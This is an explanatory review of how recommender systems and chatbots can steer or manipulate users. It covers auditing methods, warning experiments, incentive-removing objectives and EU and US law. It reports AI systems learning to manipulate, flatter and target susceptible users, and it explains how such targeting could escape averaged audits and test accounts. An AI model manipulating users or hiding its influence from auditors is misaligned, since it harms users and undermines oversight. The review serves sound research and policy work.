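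In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, for example, let the distance be 1 if a reader switches between a sponsored and an unsponsored book, and 0 otherwise. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. At least 34% of readers must therefore have chosen differently than they would have with the neutral chatbot, so the shop's performative power over this choice was at least 0.34. For a search engine, Hardt and colleagues suggest deriving a lower bound from how many clicks a result gains or loses when it changes position.

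They also prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering people instead of predicting them better, so measuring performative power helps a regulator decide which platforms to examine first. But the measure doesn't distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence. A reminder service that gets thousands of people to their medical appointments would also score highly.

### Looking for drift in records of choices

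A platform's records might show that someone is being steered, even without an experiment. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues look for signs of this in how people respond to rewards. They fit a recurrent network with only four internal units to people's choices. They then calculate its fixed points, which are the preferences it would settle on if the same event kept happening, such as choosing one button repeatedly without a reward.

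George and colleagues studied a two-button task and a go/no-go task, like those in which Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries to steer people. In the two-button task, the adversary moved the fixed point for one unrewarded button from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, which means the chance of choosing one of the two buttons at that point rose from 44% to 75%. They found no significant shift in the fixed points for rewarded choices. This would fit the adversary's tactic of rewarding the target only occasionally once people had settled on it. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for no-go symbols moved from −2.81 to +1.32.

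George and colleagues propose that auditors calculate these fixed points for each user of a real system and flag anyone who drifts outside the normal range. They also report that a person's fixed point before any manipulation predicts how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. If they measured susceptibility as the distance a person moved, that measure alone could produce much of this result. Suppose an adversary pushes everyone to about +1. Someone who started at −1 moves by 2 and someone who started at 0 moves by 1, which gives a slope of −1 even if everyone is equally easy to influence.

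All these results come from simple laboratory tasks. According to *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2024), most earlier work that modelled human choices with recurrent networks also used simple tasks. The two buttons in Dezfouli and colleagues' task carry equal rewards, so a strong preference for one is suspicious. Outside the laboratory, a user who sticks with a video channel through several dull episodes may just like the presenter.

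An auditor who could see what the machine offered, as well as what people chose, would have a more direct test. Suppose each button has 25 rewards and someone chooses the target 70% of the time. If the rewards were placed without regard to the person's choices, the person would find about 17.5 of the target's rewards and 7.5 of the other button's. In the earlier example of a designer who hides rewards, the same person found 22.5 and 2.5. The auditor could detect this gap without a model of the person, but would need the operator's records, because only they show the rewards the person missed.

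### Warning the user

Two experiments have tested whether warnings during a conversation help people resist a manipulative chatbot. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate language model detects a dark pattern. They had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot used dark patterns at ten scripted points. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative.

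Each of the five groups had 30 people. Two groups read about dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. Two other groups got the barking dog warnings, and one of these had to type a response to each warning before continuing. The table shows how often people accepted the chatbot's steered suggestions and how often they clicked a flag to report a manipulative message.

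| Group | Followed the chatbot | Flagged the message |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings they had to answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warnings reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. In that group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those without help. Requiring an answer seems to have made the warnings less effective. However, the two warning groups did not differ significantly, and groups of 30 are too small to settle the question.

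The warnings helped despite many errors. The model behind them had agreed with the script 92% of the time when the researchers selected it, but only about 80% during the experiment. In the group with dismissable warnings, almost a third of the alerts came where the script contained no dark pattern. The main result covers only the steered suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the dog also discouraged people from taking good advice.

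The second experiment, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 participants ask a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone towards risky investments. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on manipulative replies, and could open a tag to see the key phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve. On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them.

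The researchers describe this as a 78% reduction, but the true figure could be higher. The software had offered each person topics on which their first belief and confidence ratings were low. The chatbot tried to raise those ratings, but some of the rise might have happened without it, because unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. If 3 points of the rise would have happened anyway, the chatbot caused a rise of 12.3 points without the warnings and 0.3 with them, which would mean the warnings removed nearly all of its effect. The 12-point difference between the groups doesn't depend on this assumption, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

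These warnings were based on unusually good information. Before each reply, the chatbot chose a tactic and an aim, and the tags came directly from that plan. A browser extension made by another company couldn't see the plan, and the language model had failed to identify the tactics from the text alone. The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot, so it can't show how much harm false alarms would do.

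### Noticing and resisting

Recognising manipulation and resisting it are only loosely connected. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 80% of people flagged nothing, and the dismissable warnings changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation afterwards. But people may have noticed manipulation without flagging it, and those who had just read a warning had little reason to report the same message themselves. Messages in which the chatbot posed as a person received the most flags (14%), yet people still followed 73% of the accompanying suggestions. Some of those suggestions may have been good, and the experiment didn't test how often people would accept them without the dark pattern.

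Participants who saw the warnings in the DISARM experiment trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Their willingness to act on its advice fell less. Two-fifths of their messages offered no resistance. Fewer than one in twenty challenged the chatbot's motives, while about six times as many questioned what it said. People who argued with the advice tended to change their beliefs less, but they may have been harder to persuade from the start.

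A warning can therefore protect people even if they never work out what the chatbot is doing. Others may work it out and still follow its advice, as many readers did in the bookshop despite the "Sponsored" labels. A company that tests a warning should measure what users do next as well as whether they noticed the influence.

### What stays hidden

Slow changes are hard to detect because a comparison group has to last as long as the change takes. If a feed alters people's tastes over five years, some users must stay on an old version for five years while the company keeps changing the product for everyone else. Many people will leave in the meantime. If those who dislike the new version leave first, the ones who remain will look more satisfied than the original group. The longest feed experiment described earlier lasted six months.

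Tactics aimed at a few people can be hard to detect in an average over all users. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot targeted a susceptible 2% of users. Suppose a real chatbot did the same, making a harmful choice 20 percentage points more likely among those users and affecting nobody else. The overall rate would rise by 0.4 points. If about half of all users made that choice anyway, an experiment would need roughly 245,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller study could work if the researchers knew which users were targeted, but the chatbot may identify them from months of private conversation. Test accounts without such a history would receive the same good advice as users who aren't targeted.

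The operator has most of the records that could reveal unwanted influence. It knows what the system offered, what people chose, which users were kept on an older version, what the training rewarded, and why one version replaced another.

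## Can the machine's objective be designed so that it gains nothing by steering?

An operator with all those records could also try to prevent unwanted influence by revising the objective so that the machine gains nothing from changing people. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and a small example shows what each would achieve.

Each week, Ana's feed shows her either videos she has asked for or argument clips. A week of clips turns her into an argument fan, and a week of requested videos turns her back. The feed's reward is her engagement, measured in points per week:

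| | Requested videos | Argument clips |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is now | 6 | 1 |
| Ana as an argument fan | 2 | 10 |

Over three weeks, requested videos earn 18 points. Clips earn 1 point in the first week and 10 in each of the next two, for a total of 21. A feed that plans three or more weeks ahead will therefore turn Ana into an argument fan, just as Bob's system turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

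### Looking less far ahead

If the feed plans only two weeks ahead, requested videos earn 12 points and clips earn 11, so it doesn't steer Ana. The 2024 paper in which Carroll and colleagues introduced Bob describes three effects of a shorter horizon. A shorter horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. It can also remove the incentive to influence someone, as it does here, because the machine loses reward while changing the person and doesn't count enough of the later gain to make up for it. But a shorter horizon can also exclude the long-term losses that influence causes, and this can create an incentive that a longer horizon would remove.

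Clickbait is an example of this third effect. Suppose the feed can also show Ana clickbait, which earns 7 points in the first week but destroys her trust, so everything the feed shows her afterwards earns 3 points. The table gives the highest total the feed can plan for after each first choice, with the best choice in bold.

| Weeks ahead | Requested videos first | Clickbait first | Argument clips first |
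|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | **7** | 1 |
| 2 | **13** | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 19 | 13 | **21** |

Only a horizon of exactly two weeks protects Ana from both kinds of influence. To find it, the designers would have to know all these numbers in advance, and the machine might still gain from another kind of influence at two weeks. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the machine gains from influence at every odd horizon but no even one.

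It also matters whether the feed keeps making new plans. The 13 points in the second row come from a week of requested videos followed by a week of clickbait. A feed that works towards a fixed end date would show the clickbait in the last week, but one that makes a new two-week plan every Monday never reaches it, because the clickbait is always a week away.

Companies have tried longer horizons as a remedy. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored them partly to avoid clickbait. After its chatbot became sycophantic, OpenAI promised in 2025 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer horizon should discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it also rewards any change in users that keeps them satisfied for longer.

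### Penalising shifts

Another approach lets the machine plan ahead but lowers its score when it changes what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting these changes before a new recommender reaches any users:

1. Train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they picked. The network estimates each person's current preferences, and learns by using them to predict the person's next pick.
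2. Let the new recommender choose a list of items for a simulated user, and use the estimated preferences to simulate a pick.
3. Add that pick to the user's history, update the estimate, and repeat.

The network never observes preferences directly, so it relies on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, such as "people usually pick the item they value most".

The next problem is deciding which changes to penalise. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change. They list a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and penalise departures from them. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by the way preferences would develop if the person used a recommender that picked items at random. The penalised objective for each step is

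$$V_{\text{current}}+w_1V_{\text{initial}}+w_2V_{\text{natural}}$$

Each $V$ is the value of the item the person picks from the new recommender's list. The first is calculated with the preferences they have by then, the second with their initial preferences, and the third with the preferences they would have had if recommendations had been random. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the strength of the penalty.

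With both weights at 1, and assuming Ana's taste would naturally stay as it is, a week of requested videos scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. A week of clips after she has become an argument fan scores 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the feed doesn't change her taste. But the penalty only makes changing her taste less rewarding. If a week of clips earned more than 16 points from an argument fan instead of 10, a feed that planned far enough ahead would still change her taste.

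The baseline can fail too. A random feed that showed clips half the time would make Ana an argument fan in half of all weeks. Clips would then average 5.5 points across her two tastes, and requested videos 4. A week of clips for the fan would score 10 + 1 + 5.5 = 16.5, compared with 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 for requested videos, so over a long enough horizon the penalised feed would still change her. A real platform has a similar problem even with a chronological baseline, because past recommendations have already influenced whom people follow, as the 2026 experiment on X's algorithm suggested.

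Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who engaged most when they had certain tastes. The table shows average totals over ten steps for recommenders trained on the users' true behaviour.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
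| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead pushed users' preferences into one narrow region, and the short-sighted one pushed them the same way, but less far. The penalty largely prevented this. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised planner, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised recommender's high scores in the last two columns are unsurprising, since its training rewarded both.

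The more useful test is one where nobody knows how users' preferences change, so the recommender is trained on a learned model of users. The penalty still worked in this test, raising the sum of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, so an operator relying on the model would have underestimated how bad that recommender was.

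### Removing the incentive

A penalty subtracts from what the machine gains by changing someone. A more direct remedy is to design the machine's score so that it doesn't depend on the change. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for this dependence using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for the machine's decision, its reward and everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects.

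The diagram for Ana's feed has three nodes: what the feed shows, Ana's later taste, and her clicks, which are the reward. One arrow runs directly from what the feed shows to her clicks, because some videos are more appealing than others. Another runs from what the feed shows to her taste, and a third from her taste to her clicks.

Everitt and colleagues say that a machine has an instrumental control incentive over something if influencing it is a means to a higher reward. They test for one by asking whether the expected reward would change if the decision could affect Ana's taste separately from everything else it affects. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the thing being influenced, to the reward. Here, the path runs from what the feed shows, through Ana's taste, to her clicks.

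If there is no such path, the incentive can't exist, whatever the numbers are. If there is one, some set of numbers would create the incentive, but the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. The test also depends on drawing the arrows correctly. Designers choose what to reward, so the arrows into the reward are easier to get right than the arrows that describe how people change.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the feed for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separate model of Ana's original taste, so changing her taste no longer affects the reward. The feed still gains by showing videos she would have clicked on with her original taste. But if the designers train the model on clicks from people whom the feed has already changed, the feed's influence affects the reward again. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues propose training the model to predict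 how many clicks each post would get if people saw that post on its own.

A model of Ana's original taste goes out of date as she changes for other reasons. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more flexible version. They call a part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action, but counts the action's effects on everything else as usual.

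If the default is to show requested videos, the feed has to calculate its score as if Ana's taste will stay the same whatever it shows her. Three weeks of clips then score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 instead of 21, while three weeks of requested videos still score 18. If Ana would come to love chess videos under the default, the calculation would include that change and the feed could respond to it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot fetching an ice cream. The short path is worth 10 points, but someone is standing in the way. The long path is worth only 1, because the ice cream melts before the robot gets there. An ordinary learner pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A robot with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person stays put. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

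This score is hard to calculate. Over several steps, it depends on how someone who had watched the clips would behave if the clips hadn't changed their taste. No such person exists, so experiments on users can't measure that behaviour directly. Designers need a simulation or strong assumptions about how tastes change.

### Changing people without an incentive

A feed can change Ana as a side effect even if it gains nothing from changing her. Suppose clips earned 7 points from Ana as she is now, instead of 1. A feed with a path-specific objective would show them because they would earn more points than requested videos this week, and she would still become an argument fan. Farquhar and colleagues give a more serious example, in which the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them.

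The feed can also keep Ana from changing back. With the original numbers, suppose a friend's recommendations turn her into an argument fan, so clips now earn 10 points and requested videos 2. The feed's score is calculated as if she will return to her old taste next week whatever the feed shows, so it shows clips this week. The clips keep her a fan, and the same thing happens every week the feed runs, even though the score never counts her continued interest as a gain.

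Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if the delicate part is stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as being unlikely to come to harm from actions that aren't aimed at changing it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since these already withstand pressure from many sides, but they know of no way to prove stability.

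They tested path-specific scoring in the simulated news feed that Krueger and colleagues had used to show that selection among recommenders increases drift in users' interests. The scoring slowed the drift without noticeably reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. But the simulation wasn't stable, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they kept showing users the same topics.

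The simulation also explains why Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, moving recommenders between groups of users, had not worked there. The remedy reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which increased drift.

The designers still have to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but left the recommender free to build loyalty by serving people well. That freedom mattered because a machine that ignores its effect on something has no incentive to preserve it. In the clickbait example, a feed that treated Ana's trust as delicate would show her clickbait, because its score would be calculated as if her trust never fell.

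### Requiring evidence of safety

None of these remedies includes a check that the finished system behaves well. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, build such a check into the learning algorithm. The user of the algorithm defines a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, where any value above zero is unacceptable, and chooses an acceptable risk of failure $\delta$. The algorithm $a$, trained on data $D$, must then satisfy

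$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

With $\delta$ = 0.05, the algorithm may return an unacceptable solution at most 5% of the time. It splits its data in two, using the first part to find a promising solution and the second to test whether there is enough evidence that the solution is acceptable. If there isn't, it returns "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues tried this on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The new algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

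In a second test, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for simulated people with diabetes. A standard algorithm was penalized for low blood sugar but still often proposed doses that made it more common. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and with one to five months of data it could find improvements with confidence that they were safe. Relying on penalties alone is risky because an algorithm with limited data can misestimate how much harm a new policy will do.

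For a feed, a company might require 95% confidence that a new ranking raises the share of users who become argument fans by no more than 2 percentage points. Suppose that in a trial with 1,000 users on each ranking, 10% become fans under the old one and 11% under the new one. The increase is 1 point, but the upper limit of the estimate is about 3.3 points, so the new ranking fails. With 10,000 users on each and the same percentages, the upper limit is about 1.7 points, so it passes.

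The method works only if someone can recognise the undesirable behaviour in the data, even if they can't predict which policies will cause it. A meter can detect low blood sugar, but a click log doesn't show a change in what someone would want on reflection. To detect that change, the company would have to survey people, keep a comparison group, and wait long enough for slow changes to show. It could miss harm to a susceptible 2% of users if it measured only an average. The guarantee would no longer hold if the company kept testing new rankings on the same data until one passed.

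Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't prevent behaviour that nobody thought to define. The framework also doesn't determine whether becoming an argument fan is bad for Ana.

### Eight answers to whose standards count

To address that question, Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives for a machine that can change people's standards. The objectives differ in whose standards they use to score the machine's actions. The table applies them to the original example, with a horizon of at least three weeks and with people getting the videos they request if the machine does nothing.

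| Objective | Whose standards count | What happens to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | The feed changes her |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | The feed changes her, even with a one-week horizon |
| Initial reward | Hers when the designers measure them | Left alone, or kept a fan if she was one then |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the machine | Left alone |
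| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the machine may not alter how they develop | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | Hers this week, ignoring the future | Left alone, or kept a fan if she becomes one |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Left alone |

The final-reward objective gives the machine the most freedom to change people, because the people it has changed then score everything it did. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge a reply after it may already have persuaded them.

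Real-time reward can even produce behaviour that the person would reject by every standard they might hold. Suppose requested videos earned 12 points from Ana the argument fan instead of 2. Both versions of Ana would then prefer requested videos to clips. But one week of clips would still raise what the feed could earn later, so a feed that planned ahead would show clips every week except the last.

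ParetoUD, one of two new objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious. It allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another.

The cautious objectives seem to handle Ana's case well, but the same numbers could apply to guitar lessons that she finds tedious for the first week, when she would rather watch her usual videos, and loves after that. The natural-shifts, constrained and ParetoUD objectives would all stop the feed from introducing the lessons. ParetoUD would allow them only if Ana already valued the first week at least as much as her usual videos, which she values at 6 points. Carroll and colleagues work through five main examples, and under ParetoUD the machine acts in only one of them. It makes a man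 anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, and the researchers find it hard to say whether this is desirable.

Some objectives that seem cautious also permit harmful influence. A machine scored by natural shifts would still push Parfit's would-be poet into a life he hates, because he would have kept his ambition without the machine. It would also show clickbait, for the same reason as a feed that treated trust as delicate. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings.

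They remain cautiously optimistic that an assistant could make acceptable trade-offs without an objective that works in every case. People help friends whose wants are changing, usually in ways that others find acceptable, even though they have no theory of which wants should count. Societies also hold elections even though theorems show that no voting rule is perfect.

The argument is persuasive for an assistant that works closely with one person, who can explain what they want and object when it goes wrong. It is weaker for a feed, which may apply one objective to millions of people who never learn what it is. A feed's owner can also earn more by changing someone's tastes, which is not usually true of a friend. Carroll and colleagues' comparison assumes designers who care only about users' welfare, and they acknowledge that commercial pressure makes the problem worse. Over ten weeks, the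 feed in the example gets 91 points by changing Ana and 60 by leaving her alone, so any remedy that works reduces its engagement by about a third.

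## What does the law forbid?

A company that gives up a third of its engagement to protect its users may lose business to one that doesn't, so some protection probably has to come from the law. The European Union bans some kinds of manipulation by AI and separately requires large platforms to reduce the risks of their designs. In the United States, individuals and states have relied mainly on negligence and consumer protection law.

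### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that nobody may sell or use in the EU. The two that concern influence have been illegal since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), an AI system is illegal only if it meets three conditions:

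1. Technique: it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Distortion: the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
3. Significant harm: the distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

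The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

As the Commission reads the word "purposefully", the ban covers a system that uses manipulative techniques even if nobody intended it to. A system may pick up these techniques from its training data, or because people rate it more highly when it uses them, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. If the company took no suitable precautions, the chatbot is illegal, even though the company meant it to keep people healthy.

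The law makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken appropriate measures against significant harm that is reasonably likely. The European Commission doesn't define "incidental". For an adaptive machine, a sensible test would be whether the behaviour persisted because training rewarded it.

Distortion means more than a minor influence. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but they can look at particular people if the manipulation is personalised. The guidelines also note that under EU consumer law, even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. If the AI Act is read in a similar way, it might cover a chatbot that says only true things but leaves out everything its sponsor dislikes.

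Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe, widespread and lasting it is, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count. The harm need not have happened yet, and the link between technique, behaviour and harm only has to be plausible.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. A game that gives children unpredictable rewards to make them play compulsively could break this rule. The list of vulnerabilities doesn't include loneliness or gullibility, so the chatbot that targeted a gullible 2% of simulated users would probably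 have to be judged under Article 5(1)(a).

### A feed that learned to change tastes

Suppose that, without anyone planning it, a large platform's feed has learned to turn people like Ana into argument fans, because argument fans watch more videos. The platform has kept a random group of users on an older ranking, so investigators can measure how much the new one changed people's tastes.

| Condition | Would the feed meet it? | What investigators would have to show |
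|---|---|---|
| Technique | Possibly | That training rewarded the feed for changing tastes, and the change wasn't a side effect |
| Distortion | Uncertain | That users became less able to make an informed decision, as well as choosing differently |
| Significant harm | Probably not | That the new taste led to an injury, illness or serious loss |

Intent isn't an obstacle here. Harm is the hardest condition to prove, because a taste for arguments is neither an illness nor a financial loss. Investigators would need to find some other harm, such as severe insomnia. Suppose 2.3% of users on the new ranking develop severe insomnia, compared with 2.0% on the old one. With 100,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.17 to 0.43 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 10,000 in each group, the interval includes zero, so the data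 would be consistent with no increase.

Even the larger study would show only that the ranking caused insomnia. People might be staying up because the new ranking shows them better videos, which wouldn't be manipulation. The authorities would still have to connect the insomnia to a manipulative technique and a distorted decision. The connection only has to be plausible, so company records showing that the feed targeted tired users might be enough. The case would be stronger if the users were children, because Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require proof of impaired decision-making and the guidelines treat smaller harms to children as significant.

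The Commission's AI Office would probably conduct the investigation. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office oversees AI systems built into very large platforms, while national authorities handle most others.

### Is the harm threshold too high?

The ban's harm threshold allows a good deal of manipulation. The European Commission accepts that a manipulative system is outside the ban if it isn't reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Damage to someone's reasoning is therefore not enough to get a system banned, although El-Sayed and colleagues count it as a harm in itself.

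The prohibition is also hard to apply to small losses, even when many people suffer them. Ana's feed kept her up forty minutes longer than she planned. If that happened every night, she would lose about 240 hours a year, and a platform could do the same to millions of people. The guidelines let authorities consider scale and cumulative effects, but the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. An authority could reasonably decide that 240 hours of lost sleep meets that standard, but ten minutes a night probably wouldn't, however many people were affected.

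Other EU rules don't have this threshold. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main EU law against misleading and aggressive selling, the test is whether a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive counts continuing to scroll through a feed as such a decision.

A newer part of Article 5 also avoids the need to prove harm in each case. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A company breaks these bans if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar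 rule for manipulation, but it would be harder to apply because trained raters often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is manipulative, whereas an investigator can usually recognise a forbidden image by looking at it.

The case for keeping a high threshold is that advertising also works on emotions and mental shortcuts. A perfume advert may associate a bottle with romance and give no information about the scent. The AI Act's preamble states that ordinary, legitimate advertising is not manipulative in itself. But the guidelines describe lawful persuasion as open about its aims and supported by relevant, accurate information, and many adverts would not fit that description. Without the harm condition, an advertiser who used AI to tailor such adverts could face a fine of 7% of turnover if an authority considered the effect on buyers "appreciable". The threshold also protects some useful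 systems, such as the Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

Consumer law weakens this argument, since advertising has continued for two decades under a directive with no threshold of significant harm. The concern about vague rules is stronger when the penalty is a ban and a very large fine. It seems reasonable to require significant harm before banning a system, but much less harm before requiring its owner to test the design and fix it.

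### Duties to assess and reduce risk

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The prohibition doesn't require significant harm, but it excludes practices already covered by the consumer directive or EU data protection law, so its scope is narrower than this wording suggests. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those factors.

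Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Switching to that version may not undo earlier influence, such as the algorithm's effect on whom people follow. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their design, including risks to users' mental health.

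The Commission has used these last two articles against TikTok. It opened an investigation in February 2024 and published preliminary findings two years later. Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026) reports that the Commission faulted TikTok's assessment of infinite scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, and considered its screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested changes including gradually disabling infinite scroll, adding breaks at night and adjusting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok’s addictive design breaches EU law*.

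On 6 November 2026, the European Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes" on TikTok. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that the findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

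These findings aren't final. TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission has been investigating Facebook and Instagram over similar concerns since May 2024. In December 2025 it fined X, partly for selling the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified identity.

The feed that turned people into argument fans would be easier to challenge under the DSA than under the AI Act, because the Commission would have to show that the platform had failed to assess or reduce a serious risk, but not that the feed had manipulated anyone. But the company proposes its own remedies, and the Commission may spend years disputing whether they are adequate. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, argues for binding design rules instead of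 quick fixes.

The AI Act puts similar duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which names harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company has to estimate how likely and severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the process until it is. Outside evaluators usually have to test the model too.

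The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. This fits a political campaign that uses a chatbot to mislead voters, but it fits sycophancy less well, because a chatbot that flatters millions of people may do so without a strategy. But the code also lists a model's tendency to manipulate as a possible source of risk, so a careful company would test for that too.

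The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq reports that some of these requests were about safety and outside evaluations.

### Lawsuits and state laws in the United States

A US federal law, Section 230, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Lawsuits over social media addiction therefore target design features, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In the first of these cases to go to trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies have appealed, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).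 Negligence means a lack of reasonable care, so the woman's lawyers didn't have to prove that either company meant to harm her.

Also in March, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case about harm to children. In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly every US state and territory up to $18 billion in total and to change Instagram and Facebook. Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that Meta will withhold $5.3 billion of this unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements. About 9,800 personal injury cases against the four largest companies are pending.

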